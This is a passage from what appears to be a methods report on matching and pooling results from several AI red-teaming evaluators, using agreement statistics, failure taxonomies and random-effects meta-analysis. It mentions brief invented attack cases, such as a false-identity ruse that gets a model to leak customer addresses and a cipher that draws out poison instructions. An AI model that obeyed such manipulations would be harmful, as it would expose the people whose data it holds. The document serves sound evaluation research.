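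Two people can report the same totals without agreeing on a single match, because a total doesn't depend on which pairs produced it. Suppose one person matches evaluator A's first five failures to five of evaluator B's, and another matches A's last five to five others of B's. Both report 5 shared failures and 20 distinct ones, so anyone who compared only their totals would think the matching was perfectly reliable.

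The other experiment, *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), gave 52 novices the same set of problem descriptions from three think-aloud studies. Each evaluator used one of four techniques:

- matching problems that have similar solutions
- matching problems as part of setting priorities for the application's owner
- a model for comparing structured problem reports
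- the User Action Framework, a scheme for classifying usability problems

The techniques led to different numbers of groups and unmatched problems, and the groups differed in content. The evaluators said they had focused on different things.

### Whether a correct matching exists

Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers shouldn't assume there is a correct matching. They propose treating matching as a way of making sense of problems. In red teaming, a result such as "A and B found 20 distinct failures" would then depend partly on who compared the lists.

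Matchers could probably agree much more often if they had structured descriptions and a stated purpose. A developer planning repairs may treat a phishing email and a fake invoice as one failure, while a bank planning its defences may need to count them separately. Both can be right, so two people who match for the same purpose should disagree less than two who each choose their own. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review supports this indirectly, since it attributes the evaluator effect to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem, all of which a coordinator can make more precise. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's first experiment, matching in teams also appeared to improve agreement, and evaluators were more satisfied with the results.

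The usability evidence for this reply has limits, though. Hertzum and Jacobsen found substantial differences between evaluators even when they followed a strict procedure, and they don't think anyone can eliminate these differences. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (2006), a Virginia Tech thesis, developed ten guidelines for describing problems, including giving causes, user actions, supporting data and a solution. Its 44 evaluators watched the same ten-minute recording, and the reliability of detection was only 37% for all problems and 50% for severe ones. The thesis used the guidelines to grade reports but did not test whether better descriptions make matching more consistent. The most direct evidence that shared instructions help comes from a study of AI failures, described below.

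AI findings are easier to retest than usability problems. An evaluator can resend the same messages to the same version of a model a hundred times, or change one word and see whether the failure recurs. A usability researcher can replay a video of a session but can't have the same person use the interface for the first time again. Reruns can show that a failure is real and which parts of the prompt matter, but someone still has to decide whether two real failures are the same.

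The usability percentages themselves don't apply to red teaming. Jacobsen and colleagues' evaluators watched the same sessions, whereas red teams choose different attacks and so produce different evidence, which gives their lists another reason to differ. People matching usability problems can also usually refer to a particular button, menu or screen, but a language model's failure has no such location.

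### Lists, labels and pairs

People who compare AI findings can agree or disagree about three things:

- The list: would another person or model, starting from similar failures, arrive at the same categories?
- The label: would two people put the same finding in the same category?
- The pair: would two people give the same answer when asked whether two findings are the same failure?

Comparing rates by category requires agreement on the list of categories and on each finding's label. Merging findings into a register requires agreement on which pairs of findings describe the same failure, and agreement on labels doesn't guarantee that. Suppose everyone agrees that 6 of evaluator A's 10 distinct failures and 9 of evaluator B's 15 are leaks. Pairing each of A's leaks with each of B's gives 54 pairs. If each failure matches at most one of the other evaluator's, no more than 6 of those pairs can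 be matches, so sharing a label is weak evidence that two findings are the same.

### Does the same list emerge twice?

Different models can produce quite similar lists of failures. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied errors that models make when they reason from a given text. Qwen3.5-27B flagged over 30,000 individual reasoning steps and criticised each in its own words. Software grouped most of the criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories. They then repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, and got the same eight categories.

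Each category's share of errors was less stable. When Pham and colleagues sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original categories, "reversed reasoning" (such as treating a sufficient condition as necessary) made up 13.3% of logical errors, compared with 25.7% for Qwen. It ranked second among the four logical categories for Qwen but last for Gemma. Two red teams using the same taxonomy could similarly name different failures as the most common.

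People did the final merging both times, so the repeat tested the models' criticisms and cluster names more than the merging. Merging takes judgment. In the repeat, people put a cluster called "contextual contradiction" under contradiction, but put one called "direct contextual contradiction" under misreading an argument.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, built a broader list of 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. When they rebuilt the list with reworded instructions and a larger sample, 88% of the original categories reappeared. When they used a smaller model and half the original sample, only 52% did, although every category on the new list had a counterpart on the original. That second list covered 8 of the 10 most common categories, so most of the categories it missed were rare. A red team with a dozen findings will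 probably miss rare categories too.

Even the 88% depends on how the researchers matched the lists by hand. They paired "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error", and "unit conversion error" with "incorrect data handling". A stricter reader who rejected both pairs would count 13 of the 17 categories (76%) as recovered, instead of 15.

Failure lists for different systems can differ for good reasons. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, software that builds a list of failure codes from a particular AI agent system's records. The average overlap between lists for six domains was 0.14, measured as shared codes divided by all the codes on either list. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers mapped the codes to broad families of failure. Evaluators who test a chatbot and a coding agent may therefore agree on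 broad headings but share few specific categories.

### Do people give the same failure the same label?

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much a label can depend on the instructions. Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and an inspector model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of different kinds of failure in each answer. These included "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it, and "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later mistake spoils the rest.

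Of 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. The software gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tested first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was tested first. Across the six orders that could make a difference, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. A red team could produce a similar result if it files a scam email under "fraud" because fraud comes before "social engineering" on its form. Reporting how many findings fit more than one category would reveal the problem.

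Beesetty also asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the answers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The speakers and the inspector had a kappa of 0.932 on whether the final answer was correct. When they then judged whether each of 142 wrong answers showed collapse, their kappa was only 0.093, because they agreed 50.7% of the time and chance alone would have given 45.7%.

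One possible explanation is that collapse is too vague a category for anyone to use reliably. Beesetty tested this by having a different native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers, and giving the inspector model the human raters' instructions.

| Raters compared on collapse | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 0.659 |
| Inspector with its original instructions, and each set of speakers | 0.074 and 0.094 |
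| Inspector with the speakers' instructions, and each set of speakers | 0.537 and 0.636 |
| Inspector under its two sets of instructions | 0.197 |

The native speakers could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had their instructions, which included a narrower definition, an example and a single yes-or-no question. The original prompt had told the model to look for evidence of every kind of failure. Beesetty can't tell which difference mattered most. The shared example may also have led everyone to the same narrow reading, so the result shows that people can reproduce the label under those instructions, but not that the label is correct.

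The figures leave out answers that a rater marked "unclear", as the second group of speakers did for 21 of the 142. Counting all 21 as collapse would lower the agreement between the two groups from 0.659 to 0.467, while counting them all as something else would barely change it. The study is small, concerns mathematics rather than attacks, and has a single author, who served as the Telugu reviewer in the first round. But it is the best support for the reply to Hornbæk and Frøkjær, because the same model went from near-chance agreement with people to nearly the level people reached with each other.

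Some of the disagreement came from faulty text. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems left out that certain puppies had spots. The official answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. The inspector labelled 27 of 32 answers to these versions as collapse, while the two groups of speakers gave that label to 4 and 8. All four disagreements about whether an answer was correct came from text that had been cut short. Red teams should check for missing context before they blame the matchers or the taxonomy.

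Training can help people agree on labels. In *GRACE*, pairs of trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 on the category of error, even though the researchers had chosen cases on which model judges disagreed. Each annotator chose from only four categories for a given kind of task. On the much larger set that models labelled, all three judges agreed on whether a step was faulty in 79.2% of cases, but on the category of error in only 62.1%.

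Broad categories also produce more agreement than narrow ones. Cemri and colleagues compared labels from a panel of four models with expert labels on 117 records of AI agents at work. Kappa was 0.725 for three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures) but about 0.34 for the experts' 20 specific categories. When the same panel followed the same instructions with different lists, its labels matched the experts' broad areas better with AdaMAST's list (kappa 0.682) than with the list the experts had used (0.516). A good taxonomy can therefore make labelling more reliable, but agreement on broad areas does not guarantee agreement on the finer categories that developers need.

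Agreement among models can also be misleading. After the four models discussed their labels, each pair had a kappa between 0.59 and 0.79 on the 20 categories. Each model's agreement with the experts was only 0.30 to 0.33.

### Are two findings the same?

None of these AI studies had people judge whether findings from different red teams are the same failure. The closest evidence comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who had a model describe the same errors again under reworded instructions, then read 100 pairs of descriptions. The two descriptions shared an underlying idea in 45 pairs, differed only in how specific they were in 30, and named different errors in 25. Someone who relied on such descriptions to match findings could miss a quarter of true matches, even though both descriptions came from the same answer.

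Text similarity scores can miss findings that match. The descriptions "missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" scored just 0.21, although the researchers thought they differed only in detail. Checking each description separately doesn't show whether two findings match either. A judge model accepted about 91% of the original explanations as correct, but several explanations of one failure can each look reasonable, so two evaluators may describe it differently without either making an obvious mistake.

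STAR's comparison of red-team exercises is closer to the real task, but it groups conversations by topic. Weidinger and colleagues chose twenty clusters so that people could inspect them all, and fixed the settings in advance to avoid picking a flattering result. Two reviewers named the clusters independently and disagreed about only two, both mainly about refusals or an inability to answer. Their agreement on names was good, but they didn't decide which conversations belonged together, and a different embedding might have grouped them differently.

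One cluster, "demographic hate", contained 385 conversations from STAR, 346 from Anthropic and 150 from DEF CON. The exercises clearly covered some of the same topics. But there are 133,210 ways to pair a STAR conversation with an Anthropic one in that cluster, and the clustering can't show which pairs involve the same failure. Some conversations may contain no failure at all, because the comparison included unsuccessful attacks. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that stylistic differences between the models' answers may have influenced the map of conversations.

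The clusters are more useful for finding gaps. The comparison included 3,165 conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly. These conversations made up 954 of the 1,042 in a cluster about advice and recommendations, a topic the three red-team exercises had barely covered.

### A behavioural test of sameness

Evaluators could rely less on descriptions by testing whether one fix removes both failures and whether an attack that causes one also causes the other. This is a proposal, not an established method, and it builds on the one-fix rule for merging reports. Similar approaches include matching usability problems by their solutions and AdaMAST's sorting of failures by whether the remedy lies in the surrounding software, an agent's role or its knowledge of the task. Neither involves applying a fix to find out whether two findings are the same.

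For the leaked addresses, the developer could tell the model not to disclose an address unless the software has verified the sender's identity. The testers would then rerun both attacks on the same version with the same filters. B's attack originally worked in 2 of 10 reruns. If its true success rate is 20%, a useless fix would still have an 11% chance of producing ten clean reruns, and it would take 14 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

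The result also depends on the fix. An instruction never to discuss customers would stop both leaks, but also many unrelated failures and harmless answers. A filter that blocks the word "administrator" would stop A's attack but not B's, even if both have the same cause. Testers should therefore try more than one fix and include an unrelated failure and some ordinary requests as controls.

To test whether the attacks transfer, the testers could swap the false identities, putting the delivery driver in A's conversation and the administrator in B's. If both attacks still work, the particular identity probably doesn't matter. They should also try each conversation without a false identity. If the model still gives out the address, the lie didn't cause the failure, which is broader than either evaluator thought.

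Transfer alone isn't enough to merge two findings. A cipher that gets a model to reveal addresses may also get it to explain how to make a poison, and most readers would want those listed separately. One fix can also stop two attacks that don't transfer. Recording the results of the transfer and fix tests in separate columns would be better than combining them into a single yes or no. Outside evaluators can usually run the transfer test, but may need the developer's help with the fix test.

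### Measuring and reporting matching

Whatever rule the evaluators choose, two people should apply it independently to at least a sample of pairs of findings. The matchers need the purpose of the comparison, a written rule, an example of a match and an example of a near miss. They should see complete transcripts, but not the evaluators' names or category labels, which could influence their decisions. They should also be able to mark a pair "unclear".

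The choice of matchers can also affect the results. In STAR, annotators from the demographic group under attack judged that the hate speech rule had been broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. For specialised findings, at least one matcher should know the subject.

Suppose two matchers compare A's 10 failures with B's 15. One accepts 6 of the 150 possible pairs as matches and the other accepts 5, with 3 accepted by both. They give the same verdict on 145 pairs, or 96.7%, but mostly because so many pairs obviously don't match. Of the 8 pairs that at least one of them accepts, they agree on only 3, or 37.5%. Kappa is 0.53. The report should include the counts, because a reader who saw only the 96.7% would greatly overestimate how well the matchers agree on which failures match.

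With so few matches, any measure of reliability is rough. If the 8 pairs were a random sample of such cases, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Evaluators with longer lists can get a better estimate by giving the matchers extra similar-looking pairs along with some random ones, then weighting the results, as with the borderline answers in a shared test set. A convenience sample can also mislead. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, the inspector and the speakers found collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%). The large gap appeared only after results from the other languages arrived.

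The matchers can discuss their disagreements after recording independent verdicts. Discussion can improve accuracy as well as agreement. When Cemri and colleagues required at least two of their four models to support a label, one round of discussion raised the panel's kappa with the experts on broad areas from 0.500 to 0.590. But agreement after discussion does not measure how reliably two people would match findings on their own, so the report should keep the original verdicts.

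If no failure belongs to more than one match, the example gives these totals, with 5 matches assumed after discussion:

| Rule for accepting a match | Matches | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: both matchers accept it | 3 | 22 |
| Agreed after discussion | 5 | 20 |
| Lenient: at least one matcher accepts it | 8 | 17 |

An "unclear" verdict counts as a non-match in the strict total and as a match in the lenient one. The choice of rule affects capture-recapture estimates far more than it affects these totals.

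With three evaluators, a matcher may decide that a failure of A's matches one of B's, and that B's matches one of C's, but that A's and C's are different. Merging the whole chain gives one failure, while requiring every pair to match gives at least two. The evaluators should choose a rule before they start and list the chains it affects. They should also compare findings within each evaluator's own list, since one team may already have merged variants that another kept apart. This raises the number of pairs to compare for A and B from 150 to 300.

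A model can save work on long lists of findings, but two runs of the same model are not two independent matchers. The evaluators should give the model the same instructions as the human matchers, then compare its verdicts with those of two people on the same pairs of findings. They should also swap the order of the findings in each pair and reword the instructions to see which verdicts change. They should report the pairs whose verdicts change, and any on which the two people disagree, with the reasons for each verdict, so that a developer who knows more about the cause of a failure can correct the matches.

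## What a pooled rate means when evaluators differ

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have three success rates to go on: 3% from A, 15% from B and 45% from C. Even if the evaluators have settled how their categories and findings match, someone still has to decide whether to combine the rates. Calculating a combined rate is easy, but saying what it describes is much harder.

### The case for a single number

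Many decisions depend on a single number. A company that won't release a model with a success rate above 10% needs a rate to compare with that limit. If nobody publishes a combined rate, readers will probably calculate their own, most obviously the plain average of 21%, with no margin of error. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes summaries such as "82% overall accuracy" as common elsewhere in AI evaluation, although they ignore how many samples each component had. Publishing the calculation behind a combined rate at least lets readers see the weights and change them.

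A statistical model can also estimate how much the evaluators differ, which a plain average doesn't show. When an evaluator has made only a few attempts, their own rate depends largely on chance, and the model can improve the estimate by using the other evaluators' results.

These benefits depend on readers considering the uncertainty when making decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents statistical software for AI evaluation, includes no user study and leaves open whether people would ignore even well-calibrated uncertainty.

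### An average over whom?

The main objection to pooling is that nobody drew A, B and C from a population of red teams, so their average doesn't estimate a population's average the way a poll does. If the developer had hired a second team like C instead of B, the plain average would have been 31% instead of 21%, with no change in the model.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials, a practice called meta-analysis. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, rely on exchangeability and reject the idea that the trials are a random sample of possible trials. Exchangeability is a judgment that the true effects are probably similar but not identical, and that nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. An analyst can make that judgment without any sampling, which answers the objection in principle. But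 A, B and C aren't exchangeable, because C had up to ten tries at each goal and anyone would have expected its rate to be the highest. The analyst would first have to convert C's rate to a single-try rate or add the number of tries to the model as a predictor, and three evaluators are too few to estimate a predictor's effect.

An average may also fail to describe any of the results it combines. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts by AI agents to fix software problems. The agents came in 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework that supplied its tools and workflow. For 119 of the configurations, Ma and colleagues measured whether runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, then combined the results as if each configuration were a separate study. The average association was 0.006 on a scale from −1 to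 1, which is practically zero, but fewer errors went with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48. Sampling noise could account for only about 31% of the variation, so many of these opposite results were probably real.

Averaging is hardest to defend when evaluators disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises". Averaging A's strict criterion with B's lenient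 one would likewise produce a criterion that neither team uses.

### Complete, separate and partial pooling

An analyst can estimate the evaluators' failure rates in three ways. Complete pooling assumes that they all measure the same true rate and that their results differ only by chance. Separate estimates use each evaluator's data alone. Partial pooling moves each evaluator's estimate towards the group average, and further if the evaluator has little data or the evaluators seem alike.

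Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, shows how large the adjustment can be. Three model judges labelled the same 54 answers twice, once with a description of the expected behaviour and once without. Without the description, one judge's agreement with Reynolds's own labels on policy compliance fell by 16.7 percentage points, while the other two judges' agreement fell by less than 2 points. Partial pooling reduced the 16.7-point drop to 9.7 points (95% interval −1.8 to 25.7) and put the average drop at 5.2 points (−8.5 to 21.6). Both intervals include zero, so the description may have made no difference.

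The adjustment was large because the 54 answers came from only 18 test items, so luck could easily have produced much of the 16.7 points. The largest of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Reynolds repeated the calculation assuming that judges differ less or more than first assumed, and the large effect still shrank. But with only 18 items, the intervals are probably too narrow.

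### The random-effects model

The usual model for partial pooling works with log-odds. If a share p of attacks succeed, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate has to stay between 0% and 100%, but log-odds can take any value, which makes a normal distribution more suitable. For evaluator i, let y(i) be the observed log-odds and θ(i) the true log-odds that unlimited attempts would reveal. The model has two levels:

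y(i) = θ(i) + sampling error, with variance v(i)

θ(i) = μ + the evaluator's own deviation, with variance τ²

Here μ is the average of the true log-odds, and τ is the standard deviation between evaluators. More attempts reduce v(i) but not τ. The estimate for each evaluator gives weight τ²/(τ² + v(i)) to that evaluator's result and the remaining weight to μ. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and a very large τ gives nearly separate estimates.

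HiBayES applies Bayesian multilevel modelling to AI evaluations and works directly with counts of successes and failures. It can add levels for prompts within categories and for repeated attempts at each prompt. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, though users have to choose priors and check that the fitting worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, the framework that several institutes used in the joint exercises.

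### The calculation for A, B and C

This calculation uses the rates as reported, so C's rate is still per goal. The sampling variance of an evaluator's log-odds is approximately 1/successes + 1/failures. For A, the log-odds are ln(12/388) = −3.48 and the variance is 1/12 + 1/388 = 0.086.

| Evaluator | Successes / tests | Log-odds | Variance | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
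| A | 12/400 | −3.48 | 0.086 | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| B | 30/200 | −1.73 | 0.039 | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| C | 45/100 | −0.20 | 0.040 | 40.0% | 33.5% |

The common-effect average uses complete pooling and weights each result by w = 1/v. It comes to −1.45 in log-odds, which is a rate of 19.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 23%. The interval is narrow and excludes both A's rate and C's. If the three evaluators shared one rate, dividing their total successes by their total tests should also give about 19%, but it gives 12.4%. The two results differ because the evaluators don't share one rate. A ran 57% of the tests but has only 19% of the weight in the average because its log-odds depend on just 12 successes.

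To estimate the spread, the analyst first adds up the weighted squared distances from the common-effect average, a total known as Q:

Q = 11.6 × (−3.48 + 1.45)² + 25.5 × (−1.73 + 1.45)² + 24.8 × (−0.20 + 1.45)² ≈ 88.5

Chance alone would give about 2, the number of evaluators minus one. A standard method developed by DerSimonian and Laird turns the excess into an estimate of the variance between evaluators:

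τ² = (Q − 2) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 86.5/39.3 = 2.20

So τ is about 1.48, which means that an evaluator one standard deviation above the average has 4.4 times the average odds of success. The random-effects weights are 1/(v + τ²). They are almost equal, because the differences between evaluators are far larger than the sampling errors. The new average is −1.79 with a standard error of 0.87, and its 95% confidence interval is

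−1.79 ± 1.96 × 0.87, or −3.49 to −0.09

Converted to rates, the average is 14.3% and the interval runs from 3.0% to 47.7%. The 19% and the 14% estimate different things, as Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) point out in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, though software may show them in identical charts. The first estimates one shared rate, and the second estimates the median of a distribution of rates, not its mean. Under the fitted model, half of evaluators would have a true rate below 14%, but the mean rate would be about 21%, because the high rates pull it up.

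Partial pooling barely changes the individual estimates, which become 3.2%, 15.0% and 44.3%, because each evaluator's own result gets at least 96% of the weight. The results from Reynolds's judges were much noisier and differed less from one another, so the same method had far more effect on them. Partial pooling would also matter for a fourth evaluator, D, with few attempts. If the average and spread stayed as estimated and D had no successes in 5 attempts, D's most plausible log-odds would correspond to a rate of about 7%. With no successes in 40 attempts, the rate would be about 2%.

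### The average and the next evaluator

The confidence interval from 3% to 48% describes only the uncertainty about the average. To get a range in which the true rate of another, similar evaluator would be expected to lie, the analyst needs a prediction interval.

The difference is clearest with many evaluators. If a hundred evaluators had the same average and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to about 11% to 18%, because a hundred results give a fairly precise average. The prediction interval would still run from about 1% to 76%, because new evaluators would differ as much as the first hundred. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this by comparing eight real trials with no detectable differences in effect to eighty invented trials with very different effects. Both sets have the same average and confidence interval, so a doctor couldn't tell them apart from those figures alone.

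Higgins and colleagues' prediction interval, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* presents it, is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ and τ² are the estimates and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k evaluators. With three evaluators, that leaves one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7:

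−1.79 ± 12.7 × √(2.20 + 0.75), or −23.6 to 20.0

As rates, this is practically 0% to 100%. The three reports therefore tell the developer nothing useful about what a fourth evaluator would find.

The choice of multiplier has little theoretical support. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, note that the popular package metafor uses the normal distribution by default, with a multiplier of 1.96. That would give 0.6% to 83% for the same data. In their simulations, the t-based method doesn't reach its intended 95% coverage on average when there are few studies. A bootstrap method, which simulates new data from the fitted model, can reach it with as few as three. But that 95% is an average across intervals. With few studies, most intervals contain nearly all of the true rates and some contain far fewer, so a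 particular published interval may not contain 95% of them.

The confidence interval for the average is also too narrow here, because it treats the estimate of τ as exact. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, which compares methods for calculating these intervals, cites evidence that the conventional method can give falsely high precision. An alternative from Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman, which Mátrai and colleagues also describe, accounts for uncertainty in the weights and widens the interval from 3%–48% to about 0.3%–91%.

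Many meta-analyses also report I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error can't explain. It is 98% for A, B and C. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that I² is only a proportion and doesn't give the range of the effects. For example, in Ma and colleagues' results, shorter runs were associated with success in 111 of 119 configurations, and I² was 91%. The configurations were evenly split on error rates, yet I² was only 69%.

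### Why three evaluators are too few

Three results are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.8 to 10, so an evaluator one standard deviation above the average could have anywhere from 2 to 30,000 times the average odds of success. More attempts by A, B and C would barely make the average more precise. If each made ten times as many attempts and got the same rates, the standard error of the average would only fall from 0.867 to 0.866.

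A Bayesian analyst can use a prior for how much evaluators differ to rule out absurd values. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that determines when an evaluation has enough data. Its default prior for the average log-odds is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and its default prior for the spread is exponential with mean 1. Pilditch chose these priors for test items rather than evaluators, but they can show how a prior affects A, B and C.

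| Mean of the prior for τ | Approximate 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% to 88% |
| 1 (Pilditch's default) | 0.6% to 96% |
| 2 | 0.3% to 99% |

These intervals are all too wide to act on, and their limits depend on the prior. A much stronger prior could produce a narrow interval, but most of the information in that interval would come from the prior. An estimate of how much red teams differed on earlier models, based on past records, would justify a stronger prior, but no one appears to have published one. Analysts should at least repeat the calculation with different priors, as Reynolds did.

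Zero counts cause a different problem. If A had found no successes in its 400 attempts, its log-odds would be ln(0/400), which is undefined. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to A's counts. A's variance then rises to 2.0 and its weight in the common-effect average falls to 1%, so that average rises from 19% to 26% even though the model did better against A's attacks. The random-effects average falls from 14% to 11%, but it still depends on the added half success.

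A model that works with the counts directly, as HiBayES does, avoids this correction but still needs a prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which gives simple formulas for the estimate and its interval. If there are two outcomes and the prior treats every rate as equally likely, zero successes in 400 attempts gives an estimated rate of 1/402, or 0.25%. Zero successes in five attempts gives 1/7, or 14%, and nearly all of that comes from the prior. When the estimate is below 1%, Pilditch's software treats the interval as five times as wide before it checks whether to stop testing, so that rare successes have more chance to appear.

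### Uncertain matches

The calculation so far uses every success, so it doesn't depend on how categories match. A pooled rate for leakage does. The analyst can allow for doubtful matches with multiple imputation, a method that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

1. Draw one complete set of matches, using the probabilities that the matchers or a statistical model assigned to them.
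2. Count each evaluator's successes and tests under that set of matches.
3. Fit the random-effects model and record the average and its variance.
4. Repeat this many times and combine the results.

The combined estimate is the mean of the averages. If W is the mean of their variances, B is the variance between the averages and M is the number of draws, the total variance is

W + (1 + 1/M) × B

Suppose A found 8 leaks in 400 tests. B found 21 in 200, counting its 18 privacy cases and 3 of its fraud cases, which is close to the share of frauds that the doubly labelled outputs suggested were leaks. The matchers think there is a 70% chance that C's "unsafe disclosure" means leaks, which would give C 20 in 100. Otherwise it means dangerous instructions, and C has no data on leaks.

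| Meaning of "unsafe disclosure" | Average leakage rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks (70% of draws) | 8.0% | 2.4% to 23% |
| Dangerous instructions (30% of draws) | 4.8% | 0.9% to 22% |
| All draws combined | 6.8% | 1.6% to 25% |

The doubtful match accounts for only about 11% of the total variance, because the differences between evaluators are much larger. It would matter more if the evaluators had similar rates. Each draw should be a complete, consistent set of matches, because drawing each pair of findings separately could produce chains of matches that the evaluators have ruled out.

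The combined row makes sense only if the question has an answer someone could look up, such as what C meant by its category. If two matchers understand C's category but define leakage differently, 6.8% is a compromise between two definitions, and the report should give the first two rows instead.

No published red-teaming study seems to carry the uncertainty in its matches through to a pooled rate. The nearest equivalent is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which fits a Bayesian model to AI agents' results and recalculates every reliability score for each plausible set of model parameters. Its final intervals therefore include the uncertainty in those parameters.

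### Pooling the differences between two systems

A developer often needs to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, and evaluators can agree on that even when their failure rates differ widely. If each evaluator tests both versions the same way, the analyst can subtract the old version's log-odds of failure from the new version's for each evaluator, then pool the differences. This cancels out anything that multiplies an evaluator's odds by the same factor for both versions, such as a consistently lenient criterion.

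Suppose A, B and C test a new version with these invented results:

| Evaluator | Old version | New version | Odds ratio, new to old | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/400 | 7/400 | 0.58 | 0.22 to 1.48 |
| B | 30/200 | 14/200 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.83 |
| C | 45/100 | 30/100 | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.94 |
| Pooled | | | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.74 |

The original rates differ fifteenfold, but all three evaluators find that the odds of a successful attack fell by roughly half. Unlike A's results alone, the pooled result is incompatible with no improvement. The estimate of τ is zero here because the odds ratios differ by less than expected by chance.

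With three evaluators, the t-based prediction interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.04 to 6.5, so a fourth could find that the new version is worse. Mátrai and colleagues advise against taking an estimated spread of zero literally, since some variation probably remains.

Machine-learning researchers already pool differences in this way. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compare two classifiers on many data sets and pool the differences in accuracy. They report smaller estimation errors than when they estimated each data set's difference separately. Their method also gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent, which would help a developer check whether a change has made a model less safe.

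The cancellation is only partial when judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge counts 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks, for both versions. If the true success rate falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to 9.25%. Subtracting the rates cancels most of the false positives, but the measured drop is 4.25 percentage points instead of 5. The odds ratio is distorted more. Its true value is 0.47, but the measured value is 0.65, which makes the improvement look smaller.

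Errors that vary between systems don't cancel. If A, B and C had all compared Llama 2 with Llama 3 using OpenAI's moderation tool, they might all have reported the exaggerated gap that the tool produced in Wan and colleagues' experiment, and their agreement would have counted as strong evidence in a statistical model. Human labels for answers from both systems would reveal the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for assessing the judges' reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

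Different numbers of tries don't cancel exactly either. C's odds ratio of 0.52 is for success within ten tries. If all goals were equally hard, the ratio for a single try would be about 0.59.

### More attempts or more evaluators

Hardy and colleagues explain more generally which differences cancel. They analysed AI agents on 22 benchmarks and divided the variation in results among models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. A scaffold that makes every model better by the same amount doesn't affect a comparison between models, provided that all the models use the same scaffolds and tasks. A scaffold that helps one model more than another does affect it. The reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

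V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(rest)/(T × S)]

where each V is a variance, T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. More tasks reduce the task term and the last term, but not V(model × scaffold)/S. On the nine benchmarks for which Hardy and colleagues calculated this, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even infinitely many tasks would add less than 0.10. On one benchmark of web browsing, they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

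Red-team evaluators resemble scaffolds in this respect. If B's methods happen to work especially well against the new version of a model, thousands more attempts by B will only measure that peculiarity more precisely. Hardy and colleagues also estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. By analogy, a developer with a fixed budget might learn more from six evaluators with 100 attempts each than from two with 300 each. Nobody has tested this with red teams, and each new team adds fixed costs.

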